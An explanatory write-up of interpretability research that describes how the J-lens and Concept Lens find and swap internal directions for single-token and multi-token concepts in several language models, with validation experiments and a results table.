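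A model can also represent a concept outside its J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same happened across eight passages. The model must therefore have another representation of the language, which it uses for writing but not for answering questions.

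Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's vector lies outside these directions. They computed a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and subtracted the average for other concepts. The best approximation built from 16 J-lens directions typically captured only 6–7% of this vector's variance. Swapping this part for another concept's made the new concept one of the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A concept vector found by a probe or by averaging can therefore consist mostly of information the model doesn't use when it names the concept.

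Like the output table, the J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so "black hole" has no direction in the basic method. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to realise that they belong together.

### Deriving a direction for "black hole"

Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would not solve the problem, because "hole black" would get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues proposed extensions for phrases, but these take considerable preparation. Their Template Lens, for example, averages hidden states from text openings that lead naturally to a phrase, and covers only phrases listed in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduced Concept Lens, which derives a direction for a phrase on demand.

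In their main example, Llama 3.1 8B reads a description of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to get there the model presumably has to think of a black hole, which the text doesn't name. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens continues from there:

1. *Propose candidates.* It takes highly ranked tokens such as "black" as possible first tokens and has the same model complete them, given the original text. One completion is "black hole".
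2. *Derive a direction for each candidate.* It puts the phrase into a fixed carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It records the hidden states during the sentence about Paris.
3. *Compare.* It ranks the candidates and all single tokens by how well their directions match the hidden state from the original text.

The carrier's last sentence is always the same, so any difference between two concepts at those positions must have come through attention from the phrase. The direction is a weighted average of what remains after subtracting the usual hidden state at each position:

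v = Σ α_t (h_t − μ_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state at position t of the sentence about Paris, μ_t is its average over many concepts, and the weights α_t add up to 1. Gong and colleagues chose the weights using 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens provides a target direction. When the direction and the hidden state come from different layers, they look for a vector in the hidden state's layer that has nearly the same effect on the final hidden state, as estimated by J. Step 3 also compares these estimated effects, using only their directions.

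There is no independent direction for "black hole" to check the result against, so Gong and colleagues used 500 words that have their own token and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They derived a direction from the pieces and looked for the closest match among the 500 J-lens directions. The closest match was the right word for 98.0–99.8% of the words in the five models tested. The direction of the first piece, or the average of the two pieces' directions, matched the right word at most 66.8% of the time.

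This is good evidence that the derived vector identifies the whole word. It is weaker evidence that the vector equals the word's J-lens direction, because that direction only has to be closer to the vector than 499 others. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a fairly low cosine could be enough. The test also changes the tokens but keeps the letters, and the model has seen "airport" as a unit many times.

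### Retrieving phrases and swapping them

Gong and colleagues then wrote 2,400 prompts that, like the one about the event horizon, require an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. About 63% of these concepts are multi-word phrases, and the rest are single words that the models split. They counted a concept as found if it ranked in the top ten at any layer within a broad middle range, which covers 26 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

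The table also includes results with R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to be more faithful in early layers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Found with J-lens | Found with R-lens | Found with J-lens if the right phrase is a candidate | Answers swapped with J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 91.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 90.9 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 98.8 | 41.9 |
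| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 80.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 83.3 | 59.0 |

On average, Concept Lens found 36.6% of the concepts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens. Most failures came from the first step. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it nearly always reached the top ten.

The last column shows the results of an intervention on pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of different concepts. For example, both prompts might ask who invented a device, but describe different devices. Gong and colleagues removed the direction of the first concept from the hidden states near the end of its prompt and added the direction of the second. They counted a swap as successful if the model's ten most likely answers included the second prompt's answer and not the original one. Swaps succeeded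 in 15.7–59.0% of trials, compared with at most 1.6% when they added random directions of the same strength.

### Whether the carrier prompt creates the direction

Concept Lens would return a vector for any phrase, even a meaningless one, so the existence of a vector is not evidence that the model has a direction for the concept. The carrier contains the phrase and an instruction to remember it. The resulting vector might therefore represent "a phrase to remember", which may be unrelated to how the model represents black holes when processing text about gravity and light. To be evidence of a concept direction, the vector has to match something in hidden states from other texts.

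One experiment tests whether the carrier's directions match ordinary hidden states by keeping the candidates and their directions fixed and changing only the hidden state. For 98 to 204 pairs of prompts per model, Gong and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt's hidden state matched its own concept and its partner's. It matched its own better in 92.7–99.2% of cases, whereas we would expect about 50% if the directions were unrelated to ordinary hidden states. But the experiment included only pairs for which the method had already proposed both concepts. The two prompts in a pair also describe different things, so a direction that captured little more than the general topic could pass.

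A harder version used 37 pairs of concepts that start with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". Both prompts favoured the right concept in 26 pairs for Qwen3.6 27B and 25 pairs for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with about nine expected by chance. Averaging the J-lens directions of a phrase's tokens also worked for 14 of those 26 pairs and 17 of those 25. So the carrier adds something beyond the separate words, but in this small sample the separate words were often enough.

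The retrieval rates in the table are less relevant to the objection than they seem, because a model can often infer the missing concept from the text alone. Gong and colleagues had the models generate candidate phrases without a lens, kept the prompts for which the candidates included the right phrase, and ranked the candidates by how likely the model was to write them. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 71–88% of prompts. Concept Lens reached 85–98%, but in three of the five models its lead was under four percentage points, even though it could use its best result from many layers.

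The swaps, which remove one concept's direction and add another's, are the most direct evidence. Adding the second concept's direction often brought up that concept's answer, so later layers can use the vector much as they would use the concept. That would also be true if the carrier had created the vector, since adding it to a hidden state might work like inserting the phrase into the prompt. Removing the first concept's direction is more informative, because it can matter only if the ordinary hidden state already has a component along that direction. After this removal alone, the original answer stayed in the top ten in only 30–43% of trials, compared with 90–97% when the researchers added a random direction.

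At least part of each carrier direction is present when the model reads a text that never names the concept, and the model's answer depends on that part. It therefore seems unlikely that the carrier creates its directions from nothing. It is less clear how specific that part is to its concept, because the random control adds a vector rather than removing one. Removing the direction of an unrelated concept would be a better comparison. If that did similar damage, the carrier directions would share a component that the model needs for answering questions in general.

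Even a specific effect would not show that "black hole" has the same direction in all contexts. Vectors derived with different carrier prompts, and from ordinary articles about black holes, would also have to point the same way. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent the intended concept at all, since it might produce "event horizon" directly from the description.
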